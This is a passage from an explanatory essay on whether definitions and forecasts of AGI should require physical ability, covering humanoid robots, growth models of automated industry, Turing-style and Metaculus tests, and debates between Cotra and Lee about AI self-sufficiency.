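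Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and have also used remote machines for surgery and underwater construction. These cases show that a suitable machine with a competent operator can do delicate or heavy work. But they involve special equipment for places where a person can't easily go, so they are weaker evidence about whether a general-purpose robot could replace an electrician at an ordinary building site.

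Brooks and Binder disagree less about robot bodies than they seem to. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoid robots will take over people's jobs without any change to the workplace. Binder's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because he expects factories to change to suit the machines, with tools bolted onto robot arms so that no hand has to grip them. Brooks's evidence about fingers matters little in a new factory designed this way, but a great deal in repair work, where someone has to reach behind a panel in an old building and find a loose connector by feel.

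Size is another problem for humanoids. Binder mentions the Unitree G1, which costs about $13,500 but is only the size of a child. Brooks explains that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and its legs move with about eight times the energy when it starts to fall. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which is a problem if the robot is meant to work beside them.

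### Robots at work in late 2026

Factories operated a record five million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, and installed over 600,000 new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements, and the total doesn't show how many could handle an unfamiliar object.

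Humanoids are far fewer, and the figures conflict. The same federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). For the first half of 2026, a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The trade publication Digitimes put shipments at just over 22,000 for the same six months (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). The counts may cover different kinds of robots or buyers.

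Even the highest figure doesn't measure how much work the robots do. The Chinese industry report describes routine use at scale, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), which covers the same announcement, describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. A robot on a trial line may be learning a job that a person beside it still does faster. The shipments do support the argument in one way, since they show that companies can build robot bodies by the tens of thousands before the software is ready.

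### Robots that build robots

Growing at 9 per cent a year, the stock of industrial robots doubles about every eight years and would take about 60 years to go from five million to a billion. Binder thinks an automated economy could double its entire physical output roughly every year. A stock of robots growing at that pace would reach a billion in under eight years.

Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He assumed that robots and computer chips did all the work people now do, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if it put everything it made into more factories, machines and robots. Even allowing for construction delays, the economy would double in well under two years.

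Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need people to staff them. The economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing what has worn out. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could reinvest far more. Binder calculates that reinvesting even half of output would double output every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because the world has few suitable robots and few spare machine tools. He projects that electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

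*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on the forum LessWrong that uses the same kind of calculation, reports that most economists expect far less from AI, a few percentage points of growth at best. Some readers of the series questioned the physical limits, such as whether four hours of battery storage could make solar power reliable. Binder answers this kind of objection by arguing that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would do little to slow growth. He accepts that cheap oil would run out, and estimates that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

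A more basic weakness is that the calculation assumes there will be capable robots, which is what the rest of the argument is supposed to establish. Binder shows that making robots ten times as expensive would hardly slow growth, but that result doesn't cover jobs that no robot can do at any price.

Binder answers that people can do whatever is left. If robots handled 19 tasks out of 20, the workers freed from those tasks could move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is Amdahl's law again, with labour in place of time. The argument holds if workers are interchangeable. If the remaining task were fixing old wiring by feel, there would be too few electricians long before production had grown 20-fold, and former accountants couldn't do the work unless an AI could tell them what to do.

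### Former accountants with earpieces

Davidson and Hadshar expect that before robots are plentiful, an AI that has automated most thinking would direct human workers, who would do the physical work. For example, a former accountant on a building site might wear a camera and an earpiece. The AI looks at the wall, tells the accountant where to drill and which bit to use, checks the hole and gives the next instruction. They argue that AI-directed labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Davidson and MacAskill describe the same sequence in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, in which automated factories that can copy themselves come next and manufacturing with atomic precision comes last.

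The idea avoids the hardest problems with robots. People already have dexterous hands, with 17,000 touch sensors in each, and reflexes fast enough to catch a falling drill. A language model too slow to balance a robot can easily keep up with someone putting up a shelf. The AI could also improve things that no single worker controls, such as the design of the parts and the order in which they arrive.

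Tenfold growth would still be hard to achieve. Suppose a third of workers have physical jobs and everybody else joins them. That triples the physical workforce, so each person would have to produce more than three times as much as an experienced worker does now, and most of them would be beginners. They would also need far more cranes, trucks and steel, since three people sharing one excavator don't dig three times as fast. A LessWrong reader similarly objected that Davidson and Hadshar's essay considers neither Amdahl's law nor the factors of production (inputs such as land, labour and equipment).

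There is little evidence yet that AI can turn beginners into skilled workers. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI didn't increase the share of beginners who finished the core tasks. A system that watched every movement might do better than one that waited for questions. It would still struggle to teach tacit knowledge, such as how firm a tightened screw should feel, though a person can learn that by ruining a few screws.

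People also have to agree to do the work, and a newly redundant accountant might prefer early retirement to construction. Many trades require a licence. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in this kind of industrial growth, possibly one large enough that a country could lose the race to AGI and still lead in industry.

If AI-directed work became common, it would produce some of the data that robots lack. Tesla already has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, and millions of people taking instructions through a camera would record far more. The recordings would still leave out touch. Brooks describes an attempt by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT to capture it. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, and moves their own fingers to control the robot's.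 Sensors in the robot hand record what it touches.

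## How AGI tests and forecasting questions treat physical ability

A machine takes the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, by typing, so a robot hand that could feel wouldn't help it pass. Some other tests require a system to handle objects. The shortage of touch data could therefore delay AGI by many years or not at all, depending on which test people use.

### Why Turing's test is typed

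The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the typed test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. The test is based on a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. In Turing's version, a machine takes the man's place.

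Turing's test uses typed answers so that tone of voice won't give the players away. The format also draws a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". No engineer could make convincing artificial skin, and Turing saw little point in giving it to a thinking machine even if one could. He thought penalizing a machine for losing a beauty contest would be as unfair as penalizing a person for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players can boast about their strength, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

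Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gives an answer that is 100 too low, as a person might. Turing accepted that the imitation game was hard on machines, because a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think, but this objection would not matter if a machine played well.

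The remark about skin gives good reason to ignore a machine's appearance, but less reason to ignore skills such as putting up a shelf, which takes perception and planning as well as strength.

### A robot in place of the typist

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agreed that looks shouldn't count but objected that people can do much more than write messages, including recognising objects, picking them up and using them. Harnad's Total Turing Test therefore requires a robot that can do everything people do in the real world, so well that nobody can tell it from a person. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad later placed the typed test at T2 and the robotic test at T3 in a hierarchy.

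One of Harnad's reasons was that a theory explaining only a small part of what people do can easily be wrong, like a law of motion that works for only some objects. Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without the abilities needed for the robotic one. Many animals can act without language, but Harnad knew of none with language that couldn't act. Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine talking sensibly about objects "till doomsday" if it had never encountered any. Language models have made this much easier to imagine, although a chat of a few minutes or hours is a weaker test than the lifelong correspondence Harnad had in mind.

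In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) argued that the proposal contradicted Harnad's other views. Harnad holds that no behaviour gives us even probable grounds for thinking that a machine has a mind, and Hauser saw no good reason why testing more behaviour should then help. The objection matters less to forecasters, who mostly want to know what a machine can do. A test that includes physical tasks clearly covers more of that than one that doesn't.

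*Peeking behind the screen* argues that the typed test is already too hard. It compares the test to counting people as strong only if they can lift an enormous rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but nobody can, so the test is useless. Similarly, a strict enough interrogator could catch any machine that hadn't lived a human life in a human body. The interrogator might ask it to rate how much various actions involve the foot or the torso, since language models' ratings differ most from people's on bodily action.

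If this is right, typed answers can reveal that a machine has no body, because its answers about having one would contain gaps. They would not test whether the machine can do physical tasks such as putting up a shelf.

### Which definitions require physical work?

Early predictions about AI mixed mental and physical tasks. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. The same article describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The test is difficult because a programmer can tell a robot in advance where the cups are in one kitchen, but not in every kitchen.

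In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers can measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. A system without a robot could get a high score, but it could not get full marks as long as those jobs include physical work such as roofing and cleaning.

OpenAI's charter of 2018 is harder to interpret. As 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains, it defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The word "most" could let a system skip physical jobs. Suppose that physical work makes up a third of the total value. A system that outperformed people at just over three quarters of the remaining work would then cover just over half of the total:

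3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

If physical work made up more than half of the total, no system could meet the definition without doing some of it. That share depends on whether people measure work by wages, hours or number of jobs, and the definition doesn't specify which.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can do. It treats physical ability as making a system more general, but doesn't require it for AGI. The two measures are independent. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

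*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also deliberately leaves out movement and touch, in order to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten areas, based on a widely used theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

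This definition tests more than text, though. Visual and auditory processing are two of its ten areas, so a system that received and produced only text could score at most 80 per cent, and probably less because the memory tests also use pictures and sounds. GPT-5 earned 10 of its 57 points in the visual and auditory areas. A system that could take in images and sound but produce only text could earn points for understanding speech, but not for the sound of its own voice. The speed tests include moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, accurately, which is the closest the definition comes to requiring movement.

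The definition counts knowledge of the physical world. In one sample question, a system gets credit for knowing that a glass bottle dropped on concrete will probably break, but the definition includes no test of whether the system could catch the bottle.

| Test or definition | Does it require physical work? | What a system with only text output would need |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's typed test | No | Nothing more |
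| Harnad's Total Turing Test | Yes, everything people can do | A robot that accepts written commands |
| Coffee test | Yes, in an unfamiliar kitchen | The same |
| Nilsson's employment test | Yes, for a full score | The same, for physical jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear, because of the word "most" | Possibly nothing more |
| *Levels of AGI* | No | Nothing more for most of the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | A way to produce speech and images |

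### The two Metaculus questions, criterion by criterion

Metaculus combines the predictions of many volunteers, and someone must eventually decide whether the predicted event has happened. Its two questions about general AI, one on "weakly general" AI and one without the word "weakly", therefore come with a list of criteria.

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
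| Knowledge | 90 per cent on Winograd sentences | An average of 90 per cent on a multiple-choice test covering many subjects |
| Problem solving | A better score than about three quarters of students on SAT mathematics, using only images of the pages | 90 per cent on interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a model Ferrari |
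| Who could do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that the silver version used typed conversation, and a program had to convince the judges that the human was the machine. Winograd sentences test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. A well-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader who knows how objects fit into each other understands that "it" means the trophy, so the sentence tests physical knowledge through text alone.

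The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The original wording of Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus has since dropped this limit, which would be very difficult to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores an underground maze. The system has to learn it from the screen, using the standard controls and the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. A model could write the name of each button, but if it needed several seconds per command, it would have to pause the game or write a program to play it.

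None of these four criteria involves a robot, but a system that can receive only text could not meet them all, because the exam pages and the game are visual. A system that receives images and produces only text could, so the question requires more than text as input but not as output. Calling it a forecast of text-only AI is therefore misleading.

The "general" question requires a system to autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent. The system is given human-readable instructions. It is also given "appropriate actuators", so its developers don't have to invent a robot. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the full criteria.

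The other criteria have changed slightly. The older wording, which Manifold still uses, requires an average of 90 per cent on the multiple-choice test and at least 75 per cent in every subject. By February 2026, Metaculus required only the average, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*.

The conversation test is also an obstacle for a system that outputs only text, because participants can exchange pictures and audio files. A suspicious judge could ask for a photograph or voice message, which a person could send in seconds but the system would need other software to make.

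### One finished car is enough

The model car is a demanding task, but Metaculus requires only a single successful demonstration. Suppose that the kit takes 300 steps and that a robot gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing a car without an error is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one car in 20 would come out right. Nobody would hire this robot, but it would have a better than even chance of finishing at least one car in 14 attempts:

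1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

With a success rate of 95 per cent per step, the chance of finishing a car would be about one in five million. Astra's perfect score in the VIA tests doesn't rule out a 5 per cent failure rate per step. Noticing and correcting mistakes would greatly improve the odds, since most badly placed parts can be taken off.

The criterion therefore tests whether a system can ever do a long and delicate job, not whether it does so reliably. A system that met it might still be far from replacing factory workers. The coffee test is harder because the kitchen is unfamiliar, but easier because making coffee takes far fewer steps.

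### What the gap between the dates means

The median forecast is the date that the combined prediction considers as likely to be too early as too late. The medians have moved a good deal since late 2025:

| Copy of the forecasts | "Weakly general" | "General" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| March 2026 | February 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 6 months |
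| Stored in October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The Metaculus figures in the last copy may be some months older than October and may not reflect the release of Astra in September. Nearly all of the change since the October 2025 figures comes from the "general" date, which moved forward by two years and seven months. The "weakly general" date ended up only six weeks earlier.

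Robotics is only one of several differences between the questions, so the figures don't show that the gap is the time robots need to catch up, or that it is shrinking because robotics is progressing faster.

Each question resolves when a system has met all its criteria, so the last one met determines the date. One forecaster might expect a weakly general system in 2027, a robot that can build the car in 2028, and a system that can pass the two-hour Turing test in 2030. The forecaster's dates for the two questions would be three years apart, and removing the car requirement wouldn't change that. Another might also expect a weakly general system in 2027, but expect a system to pass the Turing test in 2028 and a robot to build the car in 2030. The gap would again be three years, but removing the car requirement would shorten it to one.

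Uncertainty makes it even harder to divide the gap between the criteria. Suppose that by November 2030 the car and the Turing test each have a 71 per cent chance of having been achieved, and that the two are independent. The chance that both have been achieved is:

0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50

The median date for meeting both criteria is then November 2030, later than it would be for either criterion alone.

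The "weakly general" date also has problems. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because only that test has judges trying to make the system fail. By February 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick considered every criterion met except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a single system.

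If Mollick is right, the date depends partly on when somebody tests a frontier model on an old video game. A laboratory could do that next week, which would make the "weakly general" date earlier and widen the gap without any change in the prospects for robots.

The medians also come from different groups of people, who may not have updated their forecasts at the same time. Another question in the same copy asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for a general system that can assemble the model Ferrari. The mismatch probably arises because the 357 people who answered this question have different views from the roughly 1,800 and 1,900 who answered the other two, though some forecasters may expect a superintelligence that can't assemble a model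 kit.

The uncertainty in the forecasts is also large compared with the gap. The middle half of the combined forecast for a weakly general system runs from September 2026 to November 2029, about as long as the gap. For a general system, it runs from March 2028 to October 2036, more than twice as long. The median date for a general system also moved eight months earlier between late February and March 2026, from April 2033 to August 2032.

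The best way to measure the effect of robotics would be to ask the same people the "general" question twice, with and without the car. The closest existing comparison may be a later question by Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the "general" one and came to consider its criteria out of date. His newer question requires only a stricter Turing test, with no robot, exam or programming problems. The test must last at least two hours, and the judges and human participants must all be experts on current AI and its failures and must all try to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, for example, the AI would pass if half the judges picked a human as the likeliest machine.

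Comparing this date with the "general" one would remove some of the differences, since both questions require a long adversarial conversation. It still wouldn't isolate the effect of the car task, because Barnett's judges have to be experts and the other criteria differ.

### Who built the Ferrari?

Both Metaculus questions require a "single unified software system", not a collection of specialised programs "cobbled together" for the test. The system must be able to explain its answers to exam questions and, while building the car, report its progress and identify objects. But "appropriate actuators" also need their own software to move, and language models can use robots in very different ways, so whether the AI system deserves credit for a finished model car depends on how it was involved.

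In one case, the language model writes the robot's controller. It practises in simulation, develops its own functions for gripping and fitting parts, and then runs the finished program. This should count if the model started with only general tools, such as camera images and commands that move the hand. People who make a jig to hold a part steady still get credit for the result, and a program the model has written is a similar aid.

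A strict judge could object that a program written for this kit is the kind of specialised subsystem that the clause excludes. The program also can't discuss the work while it runs, although the model could read its output and report. The more persuasive objection is that the model's contribution depends on the starting tools. If engineers had supplied a function called "attach wheel", the model would have written very little of the important code.

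In another case, the model supervises a controller that somebody else made. The model can still deserve credit if the controller simply moves a hand to any position it is given, because that kind of controller is part of the robot. Even the agents in the VIA experiment relied on an ordinary controller to move the arm to the positions they chose. But if somebody has trained a specialist neural network to assemble this car, a language model that only tells it to begin has hardly contributed.

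One way to tell whether the language model or the controller is responsible for the result is to run the controller alone. If it can still build the car, the result should be attributed to the controller. This is possible, since a vision-language-action model in one of the robot-arm experiments did better alone than with a language model correcting it. The judges could also switch to a model aeroplane, because the criteria allow an equivalent model, and a controller trained only on model Ferraris would do poorly on it.

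Developers could reasonably reply that people don't consciously control each muscle either, yet we credit the whole person with building the car. A company that sells a language model and a trained robot policy as one product could likewise argue that the product is the system. The word "unified" doesn't settle the matter, because a single neural network trained on all four criteria might be useless for anything else, while a collection of separate programs could be far more versatile. The clause is meant to describe "a single system applicable to many problems", and surprise tasks would test this better than counting the programs. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a similar test for intellectual work, in which a judge designs the task and doesn't reveal it to the AI in advance.

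In the last case, the model directs a person who wears a camera and follows each instruction. This shouldn't count, because the system is supposed to work autonomously and the person adds skill of their own. Even someone trying to follow the instructions literally would feel when a screw had gone in crooked and straighten it without being told.

A person who builds a car from an AI's instructions adds perception, touch and dexterity, which are hard to separate from the AI's contribution. Turing allowed an intermediary to read out the questions and answers, but an intermediary can repeat an answer without improving it. The case for counting the system as AGI is stronger under a definition based on economic value. If former accountants could build cars under an AI's direction, the AI would have contributed something valuable even though people did the physical work. OpenAI's charter would probably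 still exclude the system, because the charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

Disputes like these could determine when the question resolves. Under Manifold's wording, a credible statement by the developers can settle it, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Two forecasters who expect the same robot demonstrations over the next five years could still give different dates because they expect different rulings.

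### Astra and the proposed tests

The announcements about GPT-6 Astra showed that people can declare AGI without specifying a test for it. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the AGI era, and three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang mentioned OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang therefore had a commercial interest in the claim.

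The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or given a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

The society's evidence covers reasoning, computer use, web browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work. None of the results comes from a physical test, such as the coffee test or the Robot Student Test, or covers the physical jobs that Nilsson's employment test would include. The society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

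The lack of a result does not mean that Astra failed. Researchers have since had Astra control real robots to fold towels and serve hot dogs, with some success, but only in prepared workspaces. These experiments therefore don't show whether Astra could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Even non-physical tests require a decision about whether the software around a model counts as part of the AI being tested. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Robot experiments raise the same question, because a better control interface can multiply a model's success rate. ARC Prize doesn't regard even the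 higher score as proof of AGI.

The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it, so the discovery isn't evidence of what Astra can do alone. Mollick's list has the same weakness. He credits the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd sentences to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and GPT-3 couldn't have taken the images of the exam pages as input.

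The same caution applies to physical ability. The society's overview includes research on robots that handle objects and on Waymo's driverless cars. Researchers have compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. These systems show that AI can do some physical work, but Waymo's cars can't do other tasks, such as writing a proof, and their driving record doesn't make Astra any more general.

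## What a text-only definition of AGI leaves out

A definition of AGI that judges a system only by its text output would ignore both Waymo's driving record and Astra's towel folding. This omission matters because physical work is a sizable part of the economy, and machines that do well at written tasks have not so far done as well at physical ones. But some of the abilities such a definition seems to leave out have little to do with having a body, and a better text-based test could include them.

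### How much work is physical?

The best-known estimate of how many jobs people can do entirely from home comes from the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations. It ruled out an occupation if, for example, its average worker walked or ran for most of the day, or if handling objects was very important. The remaining occupations accounted for 37 per cent of American jobs and 46 per cent of wages.

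The other 63 per cent includes some non-physical work, because an occupation also failed if dealing directly with the public was very important to it. The 37 per cent is an upper limit. It includes nearly all teachers, and without them it would be about 31 per cent.

Later studies counted tasks and hours instead of whole jobs. For Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, Matthew Barnett (who wrote the "general" Metaculus question) had GPT-4o label the tasks in the same database. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimated how many working hours require physical ability.

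| Source | What it counts | Share of US work that isn't physical or in person |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages |
| Epoch AI | Tasks that people can do remotely | 34% of tasks |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% of occupations |
| Yee and colleagues | Hours that require no physical ability | About 65% of hours |

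The figures differ so much partly because some jobs, such as a receptionist's, must be done in person but may require little physical effort. A text-only definition therefore leaves out roughly a third of American work if only physical effort counts, and about two thirds if everything that people must do in person counts.

A system that did everything except physical work could meet OpenAI's requirement of outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work if work is measured in hours, but it would fall just short if work is measured by the wages of jobs that people can do from home. The share of jobs that people can do from home also varies by country. Dingel and Neiman found that it was below 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey but above 40 per cent in Sweden, so by that measure the same system would come closer to meeting the definition in Sweden.

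### If AI did the desk work and nothing else

These shares don't show how much economic output would depend on people. When machines transformed farming, food became cheap and farming shrank to 1 or 2 per cent of American output, but British textile production grew when machines transformed it. Barnett explains the difference by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. An abundance of desk work can make up for a shortage of physical work if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the scarce kind of work limits how much the rest can produce.

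Barnett's pessimistic case uses an elasticity of 0.5. If *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* the amount of in-person work and *Y* total output, all compared with today's levels, then:

*Y* = 1 / (0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*)

With an almost unlimited number of AI workers, 0.34/*R* is close to zero, so *Y* = *N*/0.66. Barnett also assumes that half the people who lose remote work move to in-person work. That raises *N* to about 1.26, so output rises to about 1.9 times its present level and then stops growing. In his optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold.

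He considers the optimistic case more likely, partly because about a third of American workers switched to working from home during the pandemic in 2020, and output fell by only about 9 per cent. But the jobs that moved were the easiest to do at home, and governments spent heavily to support the economy, so this is weak evidence about whether more desk work could replace a bricklayer. In a summary of their study for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman themselves warned that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably depend on each other in important ways.

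If the two kinds of work could hardly replace each other, with an elasticity of 0.1, the same calculation would give a limit of about 1.3 times today's output. The elasticity could also fall as desk work became abundant, since the easy replacements would come first. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links" and argues that they could prevent the rapid growth people expect from AI.

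Leaving physical labour out of the definition therefore matters, but nobody knows how much growth would be limited if that labour were not automated. Even the lowest of these figures would be a very large change for an economy, so it is worth forecasting on its own when desk work might be automated.

### What any ten-year-old can do

Exams for people can leave out ordinary physical skills because nearly everyone has them. Most people who pass the bar exam, for example, can also make coffee. A machine that does well on a written test may lack these skills, so the test leaves out more when a machine takes it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox.

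The usual explanation is evolutionary. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, points out that our ancestors faced physical challenges every day but rarely had to calculate an integral. Human minds became so good at handling objects that people don't notice how difficult it is. In December 2025, the company had its robots attempt household tasks, including peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. To peel an orange, a robot has to keep track of which parts still have skin and press hard enough to remove it without crushing the fruit.

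The paradox still describes the labour market fairly well. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses it to explain why AI has barely affected plumbing, nursing and construction while it takes over routine coding and translation. The paradox also holds for many robots. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation, reports tests of four freely available vision-language-action models. In April 2026, the best of them moved objects from one place to another at 5 per cent of human speed, and a person had to step in about every four minutes.

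General-purpose models have improved quickly at such work since then, and Moravec's observation doesn't rule out machines catching up. But as long as a system can write a good legal brief and be unable to wash a pan, a text-only definition leaves out physical skill, which testers can't infer from the system's written work.

### Deadlines and second attempts

A physical task may not give a machine the time to think that a typed test usually does. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that the real world is harder than any game or simulation because a machine has to sense, decide and act continuously, among events that it can't control or repeat.

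A written test could include some of this pressure by setting a time limit. Emergency dispatchers work mainly with words and have to decide within seconds, so even a definition of AGI limited to desk work should require quick decisions. But no desk job requires anything like the 83 commands a second needed to balance a legged robot, so the definition would still leave out that kind of speed. People's reflexes also handle much of their balance without conscious thought, though.

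Most exams also don't test whether a machine can learn from its own attempts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong when those settings are off. An AI that had read every textbook would be in much the same position as the physicists who tried to build a laser from published papers.

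Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge before anyone vanishes, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

But in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, Cotra wrote in early 2026 that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at remembering things flexibly over long periods, even when they beat experts at one-off tasks. These weaknesses also matter in desk work, as when Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. A month of ordinary office work would test this kind of learning nearly as well as a month in a factory. A text-based definition of AGI could therefore include it, as long as the definition didn't rely on short exams.

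### Could AI survive without people?

In the same newsletter, Cotra proposed a milestone that depends heavily on physical work: a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and build the robots that did all this.

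Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years and could happen within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the robots' control systems are a bigger problem than their bodies. Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands, and he emphasises repairs, because a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however clever its software is. He once visited a company whose small delivery robots carried lunches around a university campus, and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, although as far as he could tell they had needed no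 major breakthrough.

The number of robots matters too. Lee expects the move from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years. If the world's stock started at 40,000, the highest estimate of China's shipments for the first half of 2026, and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in a little over 11 years. This assumes that the early robots would already be good enough to be worth copying.

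Cotra and Lee both accept that AI could run society much sooner by instructing people through earpieces. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there to do the rest, and other people have to be at every other mine, forest and telephone pole.

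In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation by asking what would happen to an industry if all its human workers disappeared:

- At adequacy, the machines could keep producing something, however slowly.
- At parity, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- At supremacy, output would rise without the people.

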